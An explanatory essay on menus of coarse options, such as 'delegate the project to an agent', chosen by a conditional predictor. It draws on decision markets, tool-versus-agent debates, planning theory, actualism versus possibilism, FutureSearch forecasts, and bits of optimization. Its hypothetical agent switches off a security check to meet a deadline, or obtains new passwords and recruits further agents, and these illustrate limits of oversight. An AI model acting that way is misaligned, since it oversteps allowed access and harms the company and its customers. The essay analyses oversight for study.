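# High-level action options that contain open-ended search

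## What is a coarse option, and why might a menu of them restrict so little?

An AI system can take part in decisions without drawing up plans of its own. In one arrangement, people write a short list of actions, the system forecasts what would happen under each of them, and a fixed rule selects the action with the best forecast. Each item on the list is an *option*, and the complete list is the *menu*. The forecasting system is a *conditional predictor*, because its forecasts have the form "if this option goes ahead, then such-and-such will follow". The rule that picks the winner is the *chooser*. It does no forecasting; it compares numbers and returns the option with the largest one:

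`a* = argmax over a ∈ A of E[U | a]`

Here `A` is the menu and `a` is any one option on it. `U` is the *target measure*, the quantity that the predictor forecasts and the chooser maximises. It could be a firm's profit next year, or 1 if a project finishes on time and 0 if it does not. `E[U | a]` is the expected value of `U` given `a`, which is the average of the possible values of `U`, each weighted by the probability the predictor assigns to it if option `a` goes ahead. When `U` can only be 0 or 1, this average equals the probability of a 1, so the chooser takes the option with the best chance of success. "Argmax" means the option with the largest expected value, rather than the value itself, and `a*` is that option.

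Economics has a close counterpart in the decision market, where traders act as the predictor. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast of its probability. A decision market, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, consists of one such market for each possible action. Once trading ends, the decision maker uses the prices to pick an action and voids the bets on all the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager who must choose between two developers, A and B, and wants the project finished on time. One market forecasts whether A will finish on time if hired, and the other does the same for B. If the prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, the manager hires B.

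Most of Chen and colleagues' paper is about whether traders bet honestly. Suppose a trader agrees with the market about B but thinks A's true chance is 70%. Honest trading earns the trader nothing, because B gets the job and the bets on A become void. The trader can earn more by pushing B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A, and then collecting on the improved forecast for A. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule makes honesty the uniquely best policy unless the decision maker gives every action some chance of going ahead, however bad its forecast. The smaller that chance, the more the market may have to pay out. With two developers, this means an occasional poor hire. It matters more when the menu includes something risky, because the manager has to accept some chance of carrying it out.

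Even with perfectly honest forecasts, the manager in the example only chooses who does the work. If the manager picks B, B then decides which design to use, which tests to skip, and whether to work nights or pay a friend to write half the code. The price of 80% for B covers everything B might do after signing the contract.

An earlier proposal, in Hanson's *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996), leaves even more open. Each company would have a separate market in its stock, where trades are void unless the chief executive steps down within a year. The price in that market would show what traders expect the company to be worth under a different chief executive, and a price well above the ordinary stock price would signal that the current one should go. But "the chief executive steps down" specifies only the departure, so traders have to price in whomever the company would appoint next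 and whatever that person would do with it.

Besides the chooser, the set-up needs an *executor*, the person, organisation or AI agent that carries out the chosen option. An *execution* is one specific way of carrying it out, down to the individual steps. A *coarse option* is an option with many possible executions, among which the executor chooses. An option's *granularity* is how much of the execution its description fixes. Granularity is a matter of degree and has little to do with the length of the description. For example, "Build us a website, following the forty-page style guide" is a long instruction but still a coarse option.

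### Three options for one software project

Suppose a company must deliver a new version of its payment software on Friday. The target measure is 1 if the customer accepts the delivery and 0 otherwise. The menu has three options.

| Option | What the description fixes | What remains open | Who or what settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Apply this patch" | Every changed line of code | The minute at which the change goes in | A script or a technician, and nothing much depends on it |
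| "Run this fixed test plan" | Which tests run, in which order, and what happens after a failure | The test results | The way the software actually behaves |
| "Delegate the project to an agent" | The goal and the deadline | The design, the code, the tools, the spending, whom to contact, whether to bring in further agents | The agent |

The list includes the test plan because it is easy to confuse uncertainty with discretion. The predictor may be very unsure which tests will pass, but nobody chooses the results. Under delegation, much is left open for someone to choose with an aim in mind. An agent with the task of getting the software accepted will think up approaches, compare them, drop most of them, and think up more when one fails. This is an open-ended search because nobody listed the candidates beforehand.

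The arrangement therefore contains two choices, made at different times and possibly by different standards. The chooser compares three items. Afterwards the executor compares however many plans it can come up with, and the chooser has no part in that. (It is also less obvious than it looks what the predictor's number for the delegated option refers to: the plan the agent will probably pick, the best plan it could pick, or something else.)

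Delegating to an AI agent is now an ordinary option. As of October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, on their own, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### Why a short menu looked safe

Much of the hope behind short menus goes back to a distinction between tools and agents that Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. A tool then reports the result to a person in readable form, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. An agent carries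 the action out. Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software does the calculation in a separate step, so programmers can make it display the result instead of acting on it, and that a program of this kind has no reason to trick its user.

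In this picture, people's safety depends largely on somebody reading each recommendation before acting on it. *Tools versus agents*, a short essay, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who reads the two plans can reject the first.

A predictor joined to a chooser is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, since the winning option is carried out without further review. Vetting the menu has to take the place of that review. People go through the options once, in advance, remove whatever looks dangerous, and let the chooser pick from the rest. Karnofsky allowed for something similar: a tool might collect extra data through a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions", such as calls to one of Google's programming interfaces, and its operators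 could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. It matters that these actions are simple. A reviewer can approve a database query by reading it, because its text is a good guide to what will happen.

A menu of simple actions offers an answer to the objections that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Holden Karnofsky had described the tool as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky replied that no serious planner, including Google Maps, works like this, because there are far too many candidates, and that finding a good candidate is a different problem from scoring one. Anybody can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers needed about thirty years to develop a program that solves every position in at most twenty. Yudkowsky also doubted that people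 could check what the tool reported. Justifying a move by the chess computer Deep Blue would have required a search tree of billions of move sequences, and a person cannot verify from a DNA sequence that the cancer-curing protein it encodes will fold as promised.

With three simple items on the menu, the loop runs through everything, and the reader understands each item. If "delegate the project to an agent" replaces one of them, both of Yudkowsky's difficulties return, because the executor will search a space that nobody can list and may choose a plan that nobody can check.

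Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects several reasons to doubt that people will keep such items off the menu, though they could. People mostly want results, and advice is a poor substitute. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means to that. Human review is also slow. If it takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Review can also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human partners contributed a great deal for some years, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

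Whoever writes the menu faces the same pressure, because spelling out every step in advance is also slow human work, while "delegate it" is quick to write. Trading and chess are favourable cases for Gwern's argument because both have fast feedback and a clear score. A firm has more reason to pay for the slower and more detailed menu when a mistake may take months to surface.

### The worry, and the case for short menus

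A menu can look restrictive and restrict almost nothing. A similar argument in *Tools want to become agents* is that, for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool could give its owner is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the owner has no more effective resource than the AI itself. A menu that includes "delegate the project to an agent" already offers this plan. The agent could apply the patch, run the test plan, or do something that nobody at the company has thought of, so the *reachable set* of the delegated option (all the outcomes that some execution of it could bring about) probably includes most of what the patch and the test plan could achieve and much more. If the agent is good at its work, the delegated option may well have the highest forecast, and the chooser will take it. The agent then makes the decisions, including decisions with *side effects*, which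 are consequences that the target measure does not count. For example, an agent that gets the software accepted on Friday by switching off a security check scores a 1. The person who approved the menu saw no reason to remove the option, because its description sounds harmless. If the task had been to prevent human suffering, the same description would have covered both curing all diseases and killing everyone.

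Several readers who commented on *Tools want to become agents* were unconvinced. One argued that a tool told to do some finite thing and stop would not create an agent to do it, because the agent would keep running and so break the instruction to stop. The same commenter pointed out that Google Maps does not give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and still stop as instructed. That seems right for a tool that composes its own plans. It applies much less to a predictor with a fixed menu, which composes no plans and so cannot propose to become an agent, or to hire one, unless a person has already put that option on the list.

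Whoever puts an option on the menu usually also chooses the agent who will carry it out. A menu of developers A and B excludes every other developer. As long as B's skills, passwords, budget and working hours before Friday stay fixed, they limit how B can carry out the task. A manager who assigns B to the payment software need not worry that B will reorganise the pension fund. Firms often hire contractors on roughly these terms, without reading each line of code in advance, and mostly avoid serious harm.

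Much of this disagreement depends on the executor. If the executor is a contractor of ordinary abilities and limited access, a menu of coarse options still keeps most of the world out of reach. The same menu restricts an agent less if that agent can obtain new passwords, recruit further agents or find plans its employer would never have considered, because the agent can then partly change the limits that constrained B. The number of options is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how much the menu restricts.

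## What exactly is a predictor rating when it rates a coarse option?

A price of 80% for developer B must be a forecast of something, even though B has not yet decided how to do the work. The same is true of the single number that a predictor gives to "delegate the project to an agent".

Suppose for simplicity that delegation can go only three ways. The agent may work carefully, which is worth 6 to the company. It may work fast and deliver early, which is worth 9. Or it may take a harmful shortcut, such as switching off a security check, which is worth −20. These values count everything the company cares about, including side effects. The predictor assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The only other option is a fixed plan worth 4, which leaves no decisions open.

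| What the number refers to | Rating of delegation | What the chooser takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best execution | 9 | Delegation |
| The worst execution | −20 | The fixed plan |
| The execution that would in fact occur | 1.7, on average | The fixed plan |

The 1.7 is an average because the predictor has no information about which execution would occur. If its input included the fact that the agent would work carefully, it would output 6, and the chooser would delegate. The quantity in each row is reasonable to predict, and researchers have worked with all three.

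### The best execution

Planning researchers have long worked with coarse options, since nobody can plan a large project one movement at a time. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. A planner therefore works with *high-level actions*, such as giving a conference talk or typing a paragraph, and settles the details later. The planner benefits greatly if it can tell whether a high-level plan will work before considering those details.

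Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a way of doing this, which they call *angelic semantics*. It describes a high-level action by its reachable set, with end states as the outcomes. If `Exec(A)` stands for the executions of option `A`, and `end(s, e)` for the state in which execution `e` ends after starting from state `s`, the reachable set is

`R(A, s) = { end(s, e) : e ∈ Exec(A) }`

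This definition doesn't use probabilities. An end state belongs to the set if at least one execution leads there, even if the executor would never pick it. The set also depends on the starting state, so the same contractor can reach more end states from an office with the master password than from one without it. Under angelic semantics, a high-level plan succeeds if its reachable set contains a state that satisfies the goal. The delegated project passes this test because careful work would get the software accepted.

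The word "angelic" comes from programming theory. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* traces the idea to `choose`, an operator that the computer scientist Robert Floyd proposed. The operator supplies a value that lets the program finish without an error, if such a value exists. Floyd wanted programmers to be able to leave the search out of their descriptions. For example, to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a programmer can write "choose a square for the next queen" and skip the trial and error. By contrast, the analyst treats the program's input as a *demonic* choice, as though an opponent had picked it to make the program fail.

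*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) uses angelic semantics to plan robot movements. Its abstract operator is a set of detailed plans, such as all the paths that stay inside region 2 of a floor plan and end in region 3. The operator's value is the lowest cost of any path in the set, or infinity if the set is empty. Finding the lowest-cost path can be as hard as the original problem, so the planner uses upper and lower bounds on the cost. Suppose one route through the east door costs at most 12, while every route through the west door costs at least 15. The planner can rule out the west door routes without examining any of them individually. It then divides the remaining paths into smaller sets and compares their bounds. Vega-Brown and Roy found near-optimal plans this way for problems with 10^13 possible states.

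It is reasonable to predict that such a robot will carry out an option in the best way it can find, because the planner that rates "go through the east door" will later choose the path using the same criteria. A rating of 9 for delegation is right only if a different agent will also choose the best way of working. To do that, the agent must want what the company wants and be able to tell which way is best.

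### The worst execution

Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, calls a plan a solution if at least one execution ends at the goal, and a *safe* solution if the goal can still be reached from every point the plan could lead to. In one example, a plan for a harbour is to unload a ship, park the load, and deliver it from the first parking area, with no instruction for the second. If the load ends up in the second area, execution stops, so the plan is a solution but not a safe one.

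*Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives two reasons for wanting the stricter standard. The probabilities may be unavailable, or someone may want a guarantee that covers every possible outcome. Both can apply to delegation. A company that has never worked with a particular agent has little basis for estimating the probability of the shortcut at 20% rather than 2%, and it may not want to find out by trial.

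Ranking options by their worst execution, though, ignores how likely that execution is. An agent that takes the shortcut once in five projects and an agent that takes it once in a million both get −20. Almost any executor with real access could do something terrible. A plumber with the house keys, for example, could steal everything in the house. A chooser that went by worst executions would nearly always take the fixed plan. People evidently don't choose this way, since they hire plumbers. The worst execution is more useful as a separate check, alongside a rating that accounts for probabilities.

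### The execution that would occur

The average in the table follows a rule from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An option is worth the average of the ways in which it could come about, each weighted by its probability if the option goes ahead:

`V(A) = Σ P(A_i | A) · V(A_i)`

Each `A_i` is one execution of option `A`. The executions exclude one another and together cover every case. For delegation, the rule gives

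`0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−20) = 3 + 2.7 − 4 = 1.7`

With Jeffrey's rule, a predictor can group an option's executions as coarsely as it likes, provided that its values and probabilities for the groups are right. Suppose "fast work" covers two ways of working, one worth 14 and the other worth 4, each with probability 0.15. They contribute 2.1 and 0.6, which again adds up to 2.7, so delegation is still worth 1.7. The value of the best execution, however, has risen from 9 to 14 only because the work is described in more detail. A predictor that uses Jeffrey's rule can therefore rate an agent without foreseeing the agent's individual steps, at least in principle.

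A modest change in the agent's reliability can reverse the choice. If the ratio of careful to fast work stays the same, delegation has a higher average result than the fixed plan once the probability of the shortcut falls below about 11.5%. Comparing medians instead of averages would also favor delegation. Its median result is 6, because the agent avoids the shortcut four times out of five.

None of this protects the company if the target measure leaves out the harm. Suppose the measure counts only speed and the customer's acceptance, and therefore scores the shortcut at +12. The forecast becomes

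`0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.1`

and the chooser delegates. The predictor has made no mistake, since 8.1 is the correct expected value of the measure. Delegation is still worth 1.7 to the company. A greater chance of harm now even improves the rating. If the probability of the shortcut rises to 0.5 and the other two shrink in proportion, the forecast goes up to about 9.6, while the value to the company falls to about −6.4.

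### Options inside other options

Moral philosophers encountered coarse options in the 1960s, while arguing about whether utilitarianism contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the debate to Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda. Castañeda attacked the utilitarian rule that a person ought to perform an act exactly when it produces more good than any alternative. Suppose a teacher would do the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. The teacher then ought to do both, and so ought to do each. But under the rule, each act must then produce more good than the other, which is impossible. Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, because alternatives exclude each other and the teacher can do both.

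Even if the options on a menu exclude each other, someone has to decide how finely to divide them. An act usually has more specific versions, and their outcomes can differ from the outcome of the act itself. Philosophers call this the *problem of act versions*. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, illustrates it with a bag of cookies. The best thing you can do is open the bag and eat just one cookie, but if you open it, you will in fact eat them all and get sick. Opening the bag therefore has a bad outcome, even though it is part of the best thing you can do.

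*Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) gives an example in which the verdict depends on the list of alternatives. Walking while talking is best, not walking is second best, and walking in silence is worst. If the person walked, they would be silent. So not walking is the better option when the alternatives are "walk" and "don't walk", but walking while talking is the best option when the list splits "walk" into its two versions.

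The same thing happens with the software project. Between "delegate" and the fixed plan, the fixed plan wins 4 to 1.7. If the menu listed careful, fast and harmful delegation separately, fast delegation would win with 9. The same agent would behave the same way in both cases.

Three replies to the problem differ over which options to judge by their consequences.

*Omnism* applies the test to every option, however coarse. It implies that you should leave the bag closed and also that you should open it and eat one cookie, but nobody can do both. Portmore makes the same objection with the example of a doctor who could cure a patient by injecting the proper dose of a drug, but who hates the patient and would inject a lethal dose instead. Injecting the drug is wrong when judged by its consequences, yet the doctor ought to inject the proper dose, which involves injecting the drug.

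*Maximalism*, which Portmore defends, applies the test only to fully specific options. A coarser option is permissible if some permissible specific option includes it. You may open the bag, because you may open it and eat just one.

Gustafsson's view, *minimalism*, which Gustafsson also finds in Jeremy Bentham's writings, compares each act only with not doing it. It yields the same clash as omnism over the cookies, but Gustafsson thinks a person can escape such clashes. If you open the bag and eat just one cookie, opening the bag has a good outcome after all, and you have done everything you ought to do.

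For delegation, omnism and minimalism both support rating the option by what it would lead to, as long as "outcome" means what would actually happen. Maximalism seems to support rating it by its best execution, since it approves of a coarse option whenever there is a good way to carry it out. But this depends on what counts as an option for the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two senses of ability that Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) distinguished. In the looser sense, a person can perform a later act if some series of steps leads to it and the person will be able to take each step when the time comes. In the stricter sense, the person can perform it only if wanting now to do it would result in doing it. Portmore accepts something close to the stricter sense. By that standard, "delegate, and the agent works fast" is an option for the company only if the company's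 wishes today are enough to make the agent work fast.

### Professor Procrastinate

Smith also devised the standard case for this dispute, in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reads the paper, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never reads it, the student gets no job. The professor is able to read the paper, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off until it was too late.

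According to *possibilism*, she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Gustafsson gives the three outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1. Agreeing is then rated 3 under possibilism, the value of its best execution, and 1 under actualism, the value of the execution that would occur.

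Philosophers in this debate mostly write as if there were a definite fact about what the professor would do. A predictor will be less sure, and Jeffrey's rule covers that case. If the professor would read the paper with probability `p`, agreeing is worth `3p + (1 − p)`, which is better than declining when `p` is above one half.

Gustafsson shows that the two views also disagree about whether it matters how finely a menu of options is divided. Under possibilism it does not matter, because each option takes the value of its best version, and dividing the option does not remove that version. Delegation scores 9 as a single option, and after the split, fast delegation still scores 9. Under actualism the division can change the verdict, as it did with walking and talking. So anyone who thinks the granularity of a menu affects the choice is assuming that the ratings reflect more than each option's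 best version.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can require people to take a step that leads to disaster. Suppose somebody would die if the professor agreed and then failed to read the paper. Possibilism still implies that she ought to agree. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and read the paper, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not read it.

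Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty merely by being unreliable. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Simple versions of actualism imply that he ought to kill the one person today.

Christopher Woodard's example of a nervous flyer is closer to an ordinary business decision. The best plan is to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but the flyer would buy the ticket and stay home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this makes no difference to whether the flyer should buy the ticket. He argues that if it matters there, it should matter in moral cases too.

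### When the later choices belong to somebody else

In all these cases, one person makes both the earlier and the later choice. Suppose instead that a departmental secretary decides whom to ask for comments on a paper. The professor could read it, but the secretary cannot make her do so. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman holds that what one can control is what matters, and the secretary controls only the request. For the secretary, the professor's habits are part of the circumstances.

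Possibilists have said something similar about advice. Suppose the professor asks a friend whether to agree. Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson both hold that she ought to agree, but that the friend should tell her to decline because she will not read the paper whatever the friend says. Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what people say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right.

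A chooser that appoints an executor is in much the same position as the secretary or the friend. Actualists and possibilists can therefore agree that a delegated option should be rated by what the executor would do, even if they still disagree about what it ought to do. The executor may deserve all the blame if it takes the harmful shortcut, but delegation was still worth only 1.7 beforehand.

The company could influence the agent somewhat by replacing "delegate" with "delegate, with written instructions to work carefully". Suppose the instructions raise the probability of careful work to 0.9 and leave 0.05 each for fast work and the shortcut. The option is then worth 4.85, which is more than the fixed plan. "Delegate, and the agent works carefully" would be worth 6, but the company cannot carry out this option because the agent decides how to work. When an option's wording includes the executor's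 choice, the forecast takes that choice as given, even though the executor could still choose differently.

### Rating a chief executive nobody has named

FutureSearch now sells a tool that works much like the conditional predictor in this set-up. According to its manual, *Decision*, the user writes a menu of 2 to 50 mutually exclusive alternatives and a question about an outcome. An AI forecaster researches all the alternatives together and returns a forecast for each one as a probability, a quantity or a date, but the user makes the choice.

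A forecast of this kind needs assumptions about how each alternative would unfold. The tool's default assumptions are that somebody makes the decision soon, that the world responds realistically in every case, and that all later consequences count, including other agents' reactions. Under these defaults, the predictor estimates what would happen, rather than the best or worst that could happen. Users can write their own assumptions, but these replace all the defaults. For example, a user who adds only that a grant will be public also removes the default about other people's reactions.

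Jeffrey's probabilities include anything that a choice reveals about the situation, whereas the tool tries to count only what the choice causes. In *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee explains why a donor may not want to include what the choice reveals. The donation is itself evidence that the project will succeed, because the donor would not have funded a hopeless one.

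FutureSearch's *Fire the CEO* applies this method to Hanson's question of whether a firm would be worth more under a different CEO, and covers ten companies. A market conditional on a dismissal would mostly reflect the crisis that led to it, so the tool estimates what would happen if the board replaced the CEO immediately.

Hanson's condition also did not specify the successor, and comparing an option with one broad alternative can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *lumping problem*. For example, suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if he did not gamble. Gambling is then better than "not gambling", although going to work would be best. Similarly, keeping a chief executive could look better than replacing them only because the board would choose a bad successor. FutureSearch addresses this by listing possible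 successors by name, along with one unnamed hire for comparison.

The forecasts date from August 2026 and concern the value of a share on 31 August 2027, compared with keeping the incumbent. These are the results for Meta and Adobe:

| Company | Option | Median effect on share value | 10th to 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Larry Culp | +3.4% | −20% to +27% |
| Meta | Adam Selipsky | +1.8% | −17% to +21% |
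| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg stays | 0% | |
| Meta | An unnamed external hire | about 0% | −18% to +16% |
| Meta | Bill Ready | −2.5% | −21% to +15% |
| Meta | Dina Powell McCormick (internal) | −4.9% | −24% to +10% |
| Adobe | An unnamed external hire | +4.4% | −9% to +23% |
| Adobe | David Wadhwani (internal) | +3.4% | −6% to +16% |
| Adobe | Bill Ready | +1.9% | −10% to +16% |
| Adobe | Jared Spataro | +1.8% | −10% to +16% |
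| Adobe | Srini Tallapragada | +1.3% | −10% to +14% |
| Adobe | Shantanu Narayen stays during a slow search | 0% | |

These are a company's own forecasts of hypothetical choices, with no outcomes to check them against. Even in August 2027, each company's share price will reflect the result of at most one option. Some of the options are very unlikely. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the board cannot remove him, and the tool gives him a 96% chance of still being chief executive in June 2027. The figures are mainly useful as an example of how a predictor can handle coarse options.

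Every appointment in the table is a coarse option, because the new chief executive would make thousands of later decisions. In the written explanations for the forecasts, the forecaster tries to anticipate the important ones. The forecaster suggests that investors would expect Culp to cap Meta's spending on AI and separate off Reality Labs, its loss-making hardware division. But Zuckerberg would stay on as chairman with the same votes and could block both moves, which limits how much good or harm a successor could do. The forecaster expects a new chief executive at the insurer UnitedHealth to lower the company's official profit forecast soon after arriving, to make the target easier to beat.

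With the unnamed hire, the predictor also has to consider who would get the job. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, a guide to the Meta case, tells the forecaster to rate this option as an expectation over the people a real search would find. This is Jeffrey's rule with candidates in place of executions.

At Adobe, the forecast for an unnamed outside hire (+4.4%) is higher than the forecast for any named candidate. These forecasts are consistent if the forecaster expects the strongest outsiders to be people who are not on the list. For example, if Ready, Spataro and Tallapragada had a 30% chance between them of getting the job, the other outsiders would need to average about +5.5%. If those three were the only outsiders Adobe could hire, the forecasts would contradict each other, because an average cannot be higher than its highest member. (The table gives medians, but the same limit applies,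 since the median of a mixture cannot be higher than the highest median in it.) Wadhwani is an insider and is not part of this average.

FutureSearch gives two explanations for such results. *Fire the CEO* proposes that the search for names has missed the right person, which fits the averaging rule well. The guide to the Meta case instead proposes that the people a company could really hire are weaker than the job requires. This explanation fits less well, because an average over weak candidates should be low too. It would make sense if the forecaster had pictured an ideal candidate instead of averaging over real ones, and so rated the option closer to its best execution. The descriptions may encourage this, since one calls the unnamed hire a veteran "of the right calibre".

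Not knowing who will get the job should usually widen the forecaster's range for the result. It does at Adobe, where the range for the unnamed hire spans 32 percentage points, compared with at most 26 for any named candidate. At Meta, however, the range for the unnamed hire spans only 34 points, while Culp's spans 47. The forecaster may have pictured a typical veteran at Meta, rather than a mixture of very different people.

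A board that wanted the +4.4% could not choose it directly. The closest it could come is to start an open search, which is a different option. In the Meta guide, each appointment is worded so that the person accepts the job and takes over within weeks. Real candidates may refuse, and searches can take a long time. At Adobe, a slow search with Narayen still in charge is the baseline, at 0%.

Grants are coarse options too, since the recipient decides how to spend the money. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 proposals from AI safety organisations, each with none, part or all of the remaining amount funded. It forecasts the chance of a public sign, by the end of 2028, that outsiders are relying on the organisation's work. For the campaign group ControlAI, the chance that 250 parliamentarians appear on its public statements is forecast at 39% with no grant,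 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, full funding raises the forecast only from 78% to 81%.

Giving nothing is also a coarse option, because other donors may step in, and the 39% forecast includes that possibility. A user can tell the tool to assume that no one else will. If other donors would have covered part of the gap, this assumption makes the grant look more valuable than it is.

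Two predictors can read an option the same way and still disagree about it. FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, with the same instructions about causes and effects. For ControlAI without a grant, Claude Code forecast 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's own tool, partly because Claude Code accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude Code forecast 28%, compared with 11%, after finding favourable evidence that FutureSearch's tool had missed. Nobody will know which forecasts were closer until the end of 2028.

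The grant study also warns donors that the research for these forecasts concentrates on whether the stated outcome will happen, so red flags that barely change its probability get too little attention.

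## How much choice does a short menu remove when its items contain search?

A chooser with eight options compares eight forecasts, but the agent that carries out one of those options may then compare a million plans. Measuring both choices in the same unit makes it easier to see how much of the choosing the chooser and the agent each do.

### Selection in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers one. Rank every possible outcome by how desirable it is, count the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, and compare that count with the total:

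`bits = log2(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)`

The best of eight outcomes scores log2(8/1) = 3 bits, and the second best scores log2(8/2) = 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure replaces the counts with the probability of doing at least this well when nobody is steering the outcome.

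Picking one of `k` equally likely options supplies at most log2 `k` bits of selection. Choosing from a menu of 8 supplies at most 3 bits. An executor that picks the best of 2^20 (about a million) plans adds 20 bits.

These are upper limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a choice moves the probabilities of the outcomes from those of a single random draw. For the best of `n` draws, the divergence is `ln n − (n − 1)/n` nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. This is 1.7 bits for the best of 8 and 18.6 bits for the best of 2^20. Both figures are below log2 `n` because the best of `n` draws is not always among the top 1/`n` of outcomes.

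The value of the bits depends on how much the plans differ. Suppose the plans' values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Arrangement | Plans compared | Bits | Expected value of the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A menu of 8 specific plans, taken at random | 8 | 3 | 1.4 |
| One delegated option | About a million | 20 | 4.9 |
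| A menu of 8 delegated options, each with its own million plans | About eight million | 23 | 5.3 |

The executor has nearly seven times as many bits as the chooser but gains only about three and a half times as much, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general limit of this kind. If a choice moves the probabilities by a divergence of `K`, and the values have standard deviation `σ`, the gain is at most `K/t + tσ²/2` for every positive `t`. Minimizing this over `t` gives a limit of `σ√(2K)`. With 3 bits, no method of choosing can gain more than about 2.0 standard deviations, and with 20 bits the limit is about 5.3.

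### Who supplies the bits

In the last row of the table, the chooser adds rather little. One agent working alone would reach 4.9, and picking the best of eight raises this to 5.3, even with a perfect predictor of each agent's result. If the agents did no searching, the same 3-bit choice would raise the result from 0 to 1.4. The chooser's share of the total gain is therefore 27% if its contribution is counted first and 8% if it is counted last.

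Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, encountered this problem when trying to measure what tools, checkers and search each contribute to an AI system. They count how many bits the system must receive to reproduce a given answer, and credit each component with the reduction it brings. The credits sum to the total reduction whatever order the components are added in, but when components interact, each one's credit depends on which others were added before it.

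Now suppose the company bans delegation, and an employee instead writes a menu of the best eight specific plans from the same eight million. Narrowing the plans to eight takes 20 halvings, so the employee supplies the 20 bits that the agents supplied before. Both arrangements involve 23 bits in total, but with the written menu, a person does most of the selecting before the chooser starts and other people can look at the result, while with delegation an agent does it afterwards.

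Doing it beforehand is expensive if every project needs a different menu. Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which was a one-time cost to its programmers but had to search afresh in every game. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) turns the trade-off into a small model, originally about the training of AI systems. A designer has `P` bits of selection to spend on `N` situations that have nothing in common. Building an agent that can search for `x` bits by itself costs `f(x)`, and the designer spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then receives

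`(P − f(x)) / N + x`

With 100 bits and 50 projects, an employee who writes every menu by hand can put 2 bits into each. If building an agent capable of 20 bits takes 60 of those bits, the remaining 40 provide 0.8 per project, so each project gets 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 bits. The model is deliberately simplified, but it helps explain why a firm whose projects vary a lot would be tempted by coarse options.

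### The number of items and the number of outcomes

Bits measure how finely somebody selects, which is a separate matter from what there is to select from. The outcomes that the chooser and the executors can reach between them are the union of the options' reachable sets:

`R(menu) = R(a1) ∪ R(a2) ∪ … ∪ R(ak)`

The number of items on a menu doesn't determine the size of this union of outcomes. A menu of 500 patches, each specifying every changed line, can lead to about 500 outcomes. A menu whose only item is "delegate the project to an agent" gives the chooser no choice (0 bits) but may lead to millions of outcomes.

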